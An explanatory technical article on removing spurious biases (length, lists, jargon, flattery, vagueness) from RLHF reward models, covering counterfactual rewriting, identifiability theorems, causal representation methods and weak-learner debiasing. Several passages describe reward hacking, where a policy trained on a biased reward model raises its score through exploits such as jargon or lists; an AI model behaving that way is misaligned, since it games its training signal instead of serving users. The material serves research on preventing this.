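# Training reward models against biases nobody has named in advance

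## Why removing bias from a reward model usually starts with a list

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters are too slow to judge every answer that a language model produces during training, so the reward model scores the answers instead. Its scores often rise with features that do not make an answer better, such as length, and a language model trained to get high scores then produces more of those features. Most methods for removing such biases begin with a list of the biases to remove. Fewer methods attempt the difficult task of removing biases that nobody has named.

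### Learning from pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one of which a person has marked as better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying you were busy. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors agreed with one another in roughly 73% of comparisons, so such labels are noisy even when the people are carefully selected.

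To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is

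$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2, the gap is 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.31 if they were swapped. Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

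The loss also takes no account of where the gap comes from. A label records that one response won and carries no reason, so any feature that helps to predict the winner will lower the loss, whether or not it had anything to do with the person's choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. Where only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. Imagine a reward model with access to nothing but the formatting. It would fit those pairs best by giving every list a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$, which brings the average loss down from 0.69 to 0.64. The gain is small, but a list is much easier to detect than a good argument. (A real reward model also has the content to go on, so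 the bonus it ends up with could be smaller or larger.)

### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy. Reinforcement learning changes it so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, still present in most RLHF implementations in 2026. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's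 responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons in that training came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A policy that drifts far enough from those models writes kinds of text on which nobody has checked the reward model's scores.

The penalty does much less against a bias that already operates on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues give the solution of the problem in closed form:

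$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model would write two equally good answers equally often, one as a list and one as prose, and the list gets the bonus of 0.64 from above. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes the list 1.9 times as often as the prose, which is exactly the annotators' ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the list about 600 times as often. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a mild preference in the labels can still make the policy choose the list almost every time. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. He considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the score comes from a learned model and is therefore always a proxy for what people want.

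### One answer in two versions

Bharadwaj and colleagues answer the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" with "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." Their edited version makes roughly the same claims in jargon and is no more useful to the reader. It opens with "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and then describes the breakdown of stored fat and the normalization of BMI in the same style.

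Jargon is a *spurious feature* here, which is a property of a response that correlates with preference labels in the data but does not itself make the response better. If a reward model consistently gives the jargon version the higher score, it has a *bias*. An *exploit* is a response, or a way of writing responses, that scores high despite being poor, such as a page of jargon that never answers the question. A policy is *reward hacking* when it raises its score through exploits rather than better answers.

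The two versions of the response form a *counterfactual pair*, which means they differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Ordinary data cannot replace such pairs. If the jargon-heavy answers in a dataset are also longer, comparing their average score with that of the plain answers measures the combined effect of jargon and length.

The definition includes "as far as possible" because a language model told to change only one thing will usually change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting for something unrelated, so comparing the original with the rewrite would include the effect of the typos. They therefore have the model rewrite twice, first adding the feature and then removing it from the result, and compare the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so that side effect cancels. For this to work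 in general, they assume that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the feature under study. They present these conditions as sufficient and don't claim that every rewrite meets them.

### Five named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting to test reward models for five biases: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each bias, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers, and collected three human judgements on every pair. The authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions needed expertise in language processing. All four reward models they tested were trained on the Skywork data.

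They report *skew*, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the biased version higher, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree about which version is better. The right skew is the rate at which people prefer the biased version in the same pairs, rather than zero. Before any repair, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

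To reduce the bias, the researchers added training data, which they built differently from the test pairs. They took preference pairs in which neither response showed the bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the *rejected* response so that it did, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. These pairs need no new human labels, since a response that had already lost is unlikely to become the better one by gaining jargon. Suppose the reward model originally scored the chosen response 1 point higher, and the jargon raises the rejected response's score by 0.8. The gap shrinks to 0.2 and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.60, so training now pushes the model to give less credit for jargon. Training can also lower the loss by giving more credit to whatever made the chosen response better, because the two responses differ in quality as well as in jargon. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per bias were enough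 for a measurable effect.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the reward models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The averages hide a good deal, though:

| Bias | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
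|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The interval for miscalibration excludes zero only for jargon and vagueness, which account for nearly all of the average improvement. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement with people increased, if anything. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models had scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often, and on sycophancy the reward models had started out below the human rate. By the paper's own standard, there was no excess to remove in either case, but the training data penalized both features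 anyway. Whether people's liking for flattery should be the standard is a separate question. Correcting even a known bias therefore requires knowing which way the reward model errs and by how much.

The method extends to several biases at once. When the researchers pooled the data for length, jargon and vagueness, the skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%, and the skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. The researchers picked those three biases because the single-bias runs had gone well, so the test somewhat favours the method.

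### What a list leaves out

Later methods intervene in other places but still need the biases to be named in advance. *SteerRM* (2026) and its contemporaries work inside the reward model or on its scores. The earlier remedies that *SteerRM* lists include explicit controls for length and architectures that separate style from content, each aimed at a feature its designers already had in mind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons that correlate with five commonly observed spurious features and replaces their activations with median values. It leaves the bias toward lists to future work. The method in *BiasReducer* (2026) is more flexible because it selects which dependencies to reduce for each new dataset, but it selects them from attributes that its designers defined beforehand.

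Bharadwaj and colleagues need to have named a bias at every step of their procedure, to check which responses already show it, pick the pairs, write the instruction for GPT-4o, and build the test afterwards. For example, they can ask GPT-4o to add jargon to a response only after they have thought of jargon as a possible bias. An *unnamed bias*, one that nobody specified before training or before the search for biases began, therefore gets no training or test pairs. A steady RewardBench score does not rule out a sixth bias that the retraining never touched.

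Lists are easy to make and extend, the familiar biases may cause most of the harm, and the results for jargon and vagueness are real improvements. But the formula for the ideal policy applies to whatever bonus is left in the scores. If retraining removes the credit for length, the policy still gains from every other feature that earns undeserved credit, including some that hardly anyone would think to list, such as extra spaces.

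There are three main ways to try to do without the list. The first is to train a deliberately weak model, which learns mainly the easy patterns in the preference data, and use its judgements to indicate where unknown spurious features are having an effect. The second is to describe quality instead of bias. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on edits to the attributes that make an answer good and leaves the spurious ones unspecified. The third is to search for exploits and train on the ones found. *RewardExplainer* (2026) extracts six suspected mechanisms of reward hacking from 50 response pairs and uses them to retrain reward models.

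## Can spurious features be identified without being specified?

A method that works without a list of biases still has to separate merits from spurious features somehow, and the obvious place to look is the preference data. A small example shows how little the labels determine by themselves. Suppose a reward model has access to only two features of a response, its correctness $q$ and its length $\ell$, and adds them up with weights:

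$$r = w_q\, q + w_\ell\, \ell$$

Suppose that in every training pair, one response is more correct by one unit and also longer by one unit, and annotators choose it 88% of the time. If a reward model scores responses with weight $w_q$ on correctness and $w_\ell$ on length, the score gap in every pair is $w_q + w_\ell$. The loss is lowest when that sum equals 2, because $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Weights of (2, 0) reward only correctness, (0, 2) reward only length, and (5, −3) reward correctness but penalize length. All three fit the data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

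Training still ends somewhere. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, would start from (0, 0), move both weights equally and arrive at (1, 1). If the model happened to record the same difference in length as three units instead of one, the length weight would grow three times as fast, and length would account for 90% of the gap. Nothing about the annotators has changed. Researchers use the term *inductive bias* for whatever makes a learning method settle on one solution among several that fit equally well. (It is a different thing from the bias of a reward model, though it can cause one.)

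Adding a pair with a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one could distinguish between the two sets of weights, because (2, 0) scores the correct answer 2 points higher and (0, 2) scores it 2 points lower. But somebody has to label the pair first, and a person who picks the short answer has specified that length doesn't make up for an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues made the same kind of decision about jargon in advance.

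*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which preference data determine a reward. If every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing, and which texts an annotator gets is unrelated to that annotator's tastes, then the choice rates fix the difference between the rewards of any two responses to a prompt. No dataset covers all possible texts, so the paper also gives a version in terms of features. This version requires that the features capture everything affecting the reward and that every combination of their values occurs. The second requirement, *latent positivity*, is nearly violated when the features are completeness and conciseness, because a complete answer usually takes elaboration. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes the same pattern in training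 data, where people usually prefer the more detailed answer, which is also longer.

Even an imperfect correlation can make a reward model less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, and labelled pairs of responses using a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They hid both scores from the reward model and varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in the training pairs. With no correlation, the reward model reached 69.3% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% on pairs where the two qualities pulled in opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%. An ordinary held-out test would have shown the 1.5-point loss but not the 4.8-point loss on pairs where the qualities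 conflicted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would eventually separate the two qualities here, because some pairs break the pattern.

### Two impossibility results

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on what an algorithm can separate using only the structure of unlabeled data. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each underlying factor of the data. The theorem shows that for any two or more statistically independent factors, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

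Two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance make this easy to picture. Call them correctness and length, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are again independent and normal, but each is half correctness and half length. A process that starts from $u$ and undoes the rotation before writing produces exactly the same texts as one that starts from $z$. An algorithm given only the texts cannot distinguish the two processes, so a representation that separates the factors of one must mix the factors of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

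The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure a suitable inductive bias could exploit. But their experiments were not encouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, and the random seed and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

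Preference data do come with labels, so that theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, treat labelled data collected in several *environments*, meaning different circumstances such as times or places. An invariant feature is a direct cause of the label, and its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The relation of a spurious feature to the label may change. Their example has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and this distribution:

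| Which features match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only A | 11.25% |
| Only B | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In one account of these data, A determines the label with 75% reliability, and B is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Mixing the two environments equally gives B an average of 85%, and $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$, the first row of the table. In the other account, B determines the label with 85% reliability, and A is a by-product that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. This account produces the same four numbers, but now A is the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture without environment labels, some other process generates the same distribution and makes some of the original spurious features invariant. Environment labels resolve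 the ambiguity in this example, because only one feature matches the label equally often in both environments.

They also tested existing methods on images of coloured digits. In one dataset the label follows shape and in the other it follows colour, and the test images reverse the spurious correlation. EIIL, which infers environments using a first, biased model, reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the right feature and 17.8% when colour was. LfF, which learns from the examples that a shallow network gets wrong, reached 21.2% and 74.2%. A method with access to the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL and LfF each have a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, and it was correct for only one of the two datasets.

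Lin and colleagues also show that side information can replace the environment labels. They prove that, in their framework, two conditions on this information are sufficient and, under slightly different assumptions, necessary. Once the invariant features are known, the side information must add no information about the label. For every spurious feature, it must also make it possible to split the data into groups where that feature relates to the label differently. On photographs of celebrities, where smiling correlated with gender, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition. Their method, which never received the gender annotation, reached 67.3% when given seven others, such as age and eyeglasses, but stayed at 47.6% when given only one of them. The method therefore didn't require anyone to name gender as the bias, though someone still had to choose annotations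 that plausibly met the two conditions.

### Recovering the non-spurious part of a text

For reward models, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a positive result. They treat a text $T$, the prompt together with the response, as the output of an invertible function of latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as correctness or flattery:

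$$T = g(Z), \qquad Z = (Z_C, Z_S)$$

The data include the text and an observed *surrogate* $S$ for the spurious attribute, such as the response's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. $Z_C$ contains all the latent variables that are statistically independent of $S$, and $Z_S$ contains the rest. The variables may influence one another in any way, except that $Z_S$ may not influence $Z_C$.

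The theorem states that $Z_C$ is recoverable up to an invertible transformation. The learned variables $\hat Z_C$ may scramble correctness with relevance, but they hold everything in $Z_C$ and nothing of $Z_S$, which is all a reward model needs. The main assumption is that $S$ has a rich influence on the spurious variables. For every region $A$ of the latent space whose boundaries depend on $Z_S$, there must be two values of the surrogate with

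$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S = s_2)$$

The proof is by contradiction. The learned $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $S$, so any set of its values has the same probability whatever $S$ is. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on $Z_S$, some set of $\hat Z_C$ values would correspond to a region of the true latent space that depends on $Z_S$, and by assumption the probability of that region changes with $S$.

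The assumption can fail when $S$ has only two values, though Ng and colleagues say that two are enough. Let $S$ record which of two groups a response belongs to, with lengths spread symmetrically around 100 words in one group and equally widely around 200 in the other. The distance of a response's length from 150 words then has the same distribution in both groups, so a learned variable could include that distance and still be independent of $S$. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply in this ordinary case. Adding a third group centred elsewhere would make that distance depend on $S$, so a variable that included it would no longer be independent of $S$.

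The definition of $Z_S$ is also broad enough to include features that are not spurious. If the surrogate $S$ is length, completeness depends on $S$ because complete answers tend to be longer. Completeness therefore falls into $Z_S$, and the reward model stops rewarding it along with the spurious feature.

To estimate the variables, Ng and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a text into latent variables and a decoder reconstructs the text from them. Its loss has three parts:

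$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T \mid \hat Z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)$$

The first term is small when the decoder reproduces the text. The second keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a distribution in which only the spurious part may vary with $S$. The third penalizes statistical dependence, measured by HSIC, between $\hat Z_C$ and the surrogate. In a second stage, a small reward model learns from the preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss but receives only $\hat Z_C$ as input.

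On synthetic data with 20,000 samples for each of two surrogate values, the true and the learned variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For a test on sycophancy, Ng and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and in front of the rejected response in 20% of those where the user was wrong. A second test used shoe reviews in which praise went with mentions of colour and complaints with mentions of size. They then varied these correlations in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy:

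| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\hat Z_C$ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary, with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the reviews, the ordinary reward model does much worse than chance because it has learned the spurious link. The new model avoids that, but it is still only 11 points better than random scores. Most of its gain over the ordinary model's worst case of 0.31 came from changing the representation, since a reward model that received *all* the learned variables, spurious ones included, already had a worst case of 0.55. Dropping $\hat Z_S$ added the last five points and cut the measured reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

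The sycophancy test also falls outside the theorem, which requires $Z_C$ to be independent of $S$. The inserted phrase goes with correct answers by construction, so correctness is not independent of $S$. The result is evidence that the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions. In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the surrogate, so they had already named the bias.

### Several labelers in place of a named bias

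The second theorem of Ng and colleagues needs no surrogate. It uses $K$ labelers, each of whom rewards a text according to a subset $A_k$ of the latent variables:

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Suppose one labeler rewards correctness, relevance and length, and another rewards correctness, relevance and flattery. The variables they share are correctness and relevance. The theorem states that the shared variables are recoverable, again up to an invertible transformation, and nobody has to know that length or flattery was involved. It takes a good many assumptions to get there:

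| Assumption | What it asks of preference data |
|---|---|
| Rewards are linear in the latent variables | Length has one fixed weight per labeler, unless some variable already encodes whether the length suits the prompt |
| The distribution of a reward determines its parameters | Holds for common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian |
| The latent values span all $n$ dimensions | Correctness and length do not always rise and fall together |
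| The labelers' weights span all $n$ dimensions | At least as many different weightings as latent variables |
| Weights vary freely among labelers who use the same variables | No fixed ratio between, say, the weights for correctness and length |
| Every labeler uses every non-spurious variable | Nobody ignores correctness |
| No spurious variable is common to all labelers | Somebody is indifferent to length |

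The proof also covers only solutions that use no more variables for each labeler than the true reward does, and no more shared variables than actually exist. Nobody knows those numbers in practice. The theorem applies to numerical rewards from known labelers, whereas a preference label records only which response won.

The last two assumptions in the table justify treating shared variables as *non-spurious*, but they are difficult to satisfy together. Adding labelers makes it less likely that all of them like long answers, but more likely that one of them never checks facts. If one of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had ignored correctness, correctness would have dropped out of the shared set. And if every labeler shares the taste for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, list formatting counts as non-spurious under the theorem. Ng and colleagues acknowledge both limits and report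 no experiment with this version of the method.

### Sorting features by whether they predict the label

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a system that splits the reward model's internal representation of a text into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. It uses neither a surrogate nor the identity of the labelers. A second network tries to predict the preference labels from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Where a feature goes therefore depends on whether it helps to predict the label. But in the opening example, length predicts the label exactly as well as correctness does, so this rule would put length in the causal part. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which might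 exclude one of two redundant features, though not necessarily the spurious one.

The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. If the insertions are independent, the response with the phrase is the chosen one in 94% of the pairs where only one response has it. A reward model that could use only this phrase would give it a bonus of $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. On test data with the phrase inserted at random, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 points for CausalRM. It fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but has no non-causal part.

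The phrase predicted the label very well, so an inductive bias of the architecture and training, not the sorting rule, must have kept it from dominating the score. Yang and colleagues also found that scores on mathematical answers hardly varied with length. But two known features are little evidence of how the method would treat an unknown one, and the digit experiments by Lin and colleagues show that an inductive bias that suits one dataset can fail on another.

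Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a limit to what architecture can achieve. They simulated annotators who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and controlled how often each group saw the kind of prompt that normally went to the other. When the groups never saw each other's prompts, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on the combinations of prompt and objective missing from training, including one with an adversarial network much like CausalRM's. Once the training data contained some of those combinations, all three improved, and the adversarial model did best. They recommend collecting preference data with deliberately varied features instead of relying on whatever pairs users happen to produce. A person has to judge the new combinations, so this approach still needs labelled pairs like the one in the opening example.

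### When the same feature is a merit

Length can be a merit in some answers, although the discussion so far has treated it as simply spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. The right amount of hedging also depends on the prompt. "I can't be sure" is a merit in an answer about a rash that nobody has examined, but a fault when the question is what seven times eight is. A reward model made fully independent of length or hedging would lose the bias, but it would also stop rewarding these features where they make an answer better. Training needs to remove credit for a feature only on the prompts where it is undeserved, and identifying those prompts requires a view of what makes an answer good.

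Even perfect data could not show that rewarding flattery is a bias. With unlimited labels covering every combination of features, we could measure how much flattery raises the chance that people choose a response, for every kind of prompt. If the effect were large, flattery would be a real cause of people's preferences, and a reward model that credited it would be predicting them correctly. Calling this a bias assumes that people's choices are not the final standard, which no statistical analysis of those choices can establish.

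A person therefore has to specify something, and methods differ in what that is. Bharadwaj and colleagues specify the bias, as do Ng and colleagues when they supply a surrogate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* starts by specifying quality. Lin and colleagues, and Ng and colleagues in their second theorem, specify assumptions about how the data arose, such as which tastes the labelers share. These assumptions need not name any bias, but they are hard to check because a wrong one may fit the training data as well as a right one. Searching for exploits only postpones the specification. Nobody has to think of extra spaces beforehand, but when the search finds a high-scoring response full of them, a person or another model still has to judge that the response is poor.

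## Using a weak model to stand in for unknown shortcuts

Researchers who have no list of biases can instead assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. Counting words or spotting bullet points, for example, is easier than judging whether an answer is right. A model too limited to learn the real task may still learn the shortcuts, and wherever it gives a confident answer, a shortcut was probably enough. Researchers can then train a full-sized model to rely on something else without identifying the shortcuts. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that trivial solutions to problems engineers have worked on for decades are unlikely to hold up in new conditions. It also concedes that nobody can know for certain what counts as a shortcut.

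### What a very small model gets wrong

The idea comes from text classification. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) worked on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The usual training set, MNLI, has 433,000 labelled examples and two well-known shortcuts. Hypotheses with a word like "not" or "never" tend to be contradictions, and hypotheses that share many words with the premise tend to be entailments.

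A *weak learner* is a model kept small or trained briefly so that it learns mainly the easy patterns. Theirs was TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, and their main model was BERT-base, which has 110 million. After training on the same data, TinyBERT classified 67% of new MNLI examples correctly and BERT-base classified 84%.

Sanh and colleagues then sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those (also 43% of the total) the two sentences shared five or more words. So 86% of the errors fit one of the two known shortcuts, although nobody had specified either one in training.

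This is good evidence that a weak learner finds shortcuts, but the researchers sorted the errors by biases that other people had already described. They did notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often appeared alongside a prediction of contradiction, but left that for later work.

### Training the main model on the remainder

To use the weak learner, Sanh and colleagues add its scores to those of the main model. If $w_j$ and $m_j$ are the two models' scores for label $j$, the combined score is

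$$e_j = w_j + m_j$$

Adding the two models' scores amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling, so the technique is called a *product of experts*. The weak learner stays frozen while training changes the main model to lower the ordinary classification loss of the combined scores. Afterwards the researchers use the main model alone.

When the weak learner is confidently right, the combined prediction is already right, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the weak learner has low confidence, the main model learns as it would in ordinary training. When the weak learner is confidently wrong, the main model has to outweigh the error, so it learns the most from these examples.

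HANS, a test set of 30,000 examples, checks whether a model depends on shared words. In half of the examples, the word overlap gives the right answer. In the other half it misleads, as it would for "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse", where the words are the same but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap misleading |
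|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (weak learner) | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT-base, both losses combined | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

Accuracy doubled on the misleading half, but fell 3 points on MNLI and 17 points on the examples where the overlap pointed to the right answer. Scores on other tests changed much less. On a harder part of MNLI, which leaves out examples that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.5%. On reading-comprehension questions with a distracting sentence added to the passage, the score rose from 54.0 to 54.9, or to 56.8 with both losses combined. The large improvement came on a test built around the shortcut that TinyBERT relied on almost completely.

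In a controlled experiment, Sanh and colleagues began each hypothesis with a digit that usually indicated the correct label. When the digit was right in most of the examples, the product of experts resisted this shortcut better than ordinary training did. As the share of examples with a correct digit approached 100%, the product of experts also lost accuracy, because hardly any examples were left in which the digit was wrong.

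Other researchers make the weak model differently. In concurrent work, Utama and colleagues (2020) trained a full-sized BERT-base on only 2,000 examples and got similar results on HANS. Nam and colleagues (2020) train the biased network alongside the main one. Their method, LfF, did well on only one of Lin and colleagues' two datasets of digits.

Dagaev and colleagues first train a small image network, then train the main model with each example's loss multiplied by one minus the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. They tested this on photographs, adding a shortcut such as a short coloured line to 30% of the training images. The resulting weights separated images with the shortcut from the rest with about 91% accuracy. Weights from a full-sized network were 70% accurate, the same as always answering "no shortcut", so limiting the network's capacity was essential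 here.

### The same formula for preference pairs

With preference pairs, the product of experts becomes a sum of two score gaps between the chosen and the rejected response, $\Delta_m$ for the main reward model and $\Delta_w$ for the weak learner. The combined probability of the label is

$$p = \sigma(\Delta_m + \Delta_w)$$

The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the main gap has size $1 - p$, which determines how strongly a pair pushes the main reward model to widen the gap.

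Suppose the main gap starts at zero. If the weak learner gives the chosen response a probability of 95%, the pair has a gradient weight of 0.05. If it gives the rejected response 95%, the weight is 0.95. One pair of the second kind therefore counts as much as 19 of the first. In ordinary training, both would start with a weight of 0.5.

Dagaev and colleagues' weighting gives the same ratio at the start, but the two methods diverge later. If the weak learner got a pair wrong with 95% confidence and the main reward model's gap on that pair has grown to 3, the gradient is still 0.49 under the product of experts, compared with 0.05 under fixed weights. The product of experts keeps the gradient large until the main reward model's gap offsets the weak learner's error.

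The preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in annotators shows why this weighting can remove a bias. A weak learner that learns only this preference gives a list its observed 65.5% chance of winning, so pairs where the list won get a weight of 0.345 and pairs where it lost get 0.655. The total push toward lists, $0.655 \times 0.345 \approx 0.226$, then equals the total push against them, $0.345 \times 0.655$. Training therefore gives the main reward model no net push to favor lists, provided that the list format is unrelated to the quality of the content.

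More generally, suppose that people choose one response over the other with probability $p^*$. With enough data and a flexible main model, the loss is lowest when

$$\Delta_m = \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \Delta_w$$

The main reward model learns what remains of people's preferences after the weak learner's gap is subtracted. The formula does not restrict this subtraction to spurious features.

### Easy merits, wrong labels and difficult biases

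Some merits are easy to detect. A weak model could learn to check whether a response is on topic, complete and in the user's language. Suppose off-topic responses lose 95% of the time and the weak model has learned this. Its gap is then $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, the remainder is zero, and the main reward model doesn't reward staying on topic. That would be worse than a bias toward lists, because a policy trained on those scores could go off topic without losing any reward.

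Sanh and colleagues suspected something similar in reading comprehension, where adding the ordinary loss back improved results even on the misleading questions. They suggest that the weak learner had picked up some useful information, and that it was a mistake to remove all of it. Mixing the losses is a reasonable compromise, but it restores some credit for shortcuts as well as for merits, as the HANS figures show.

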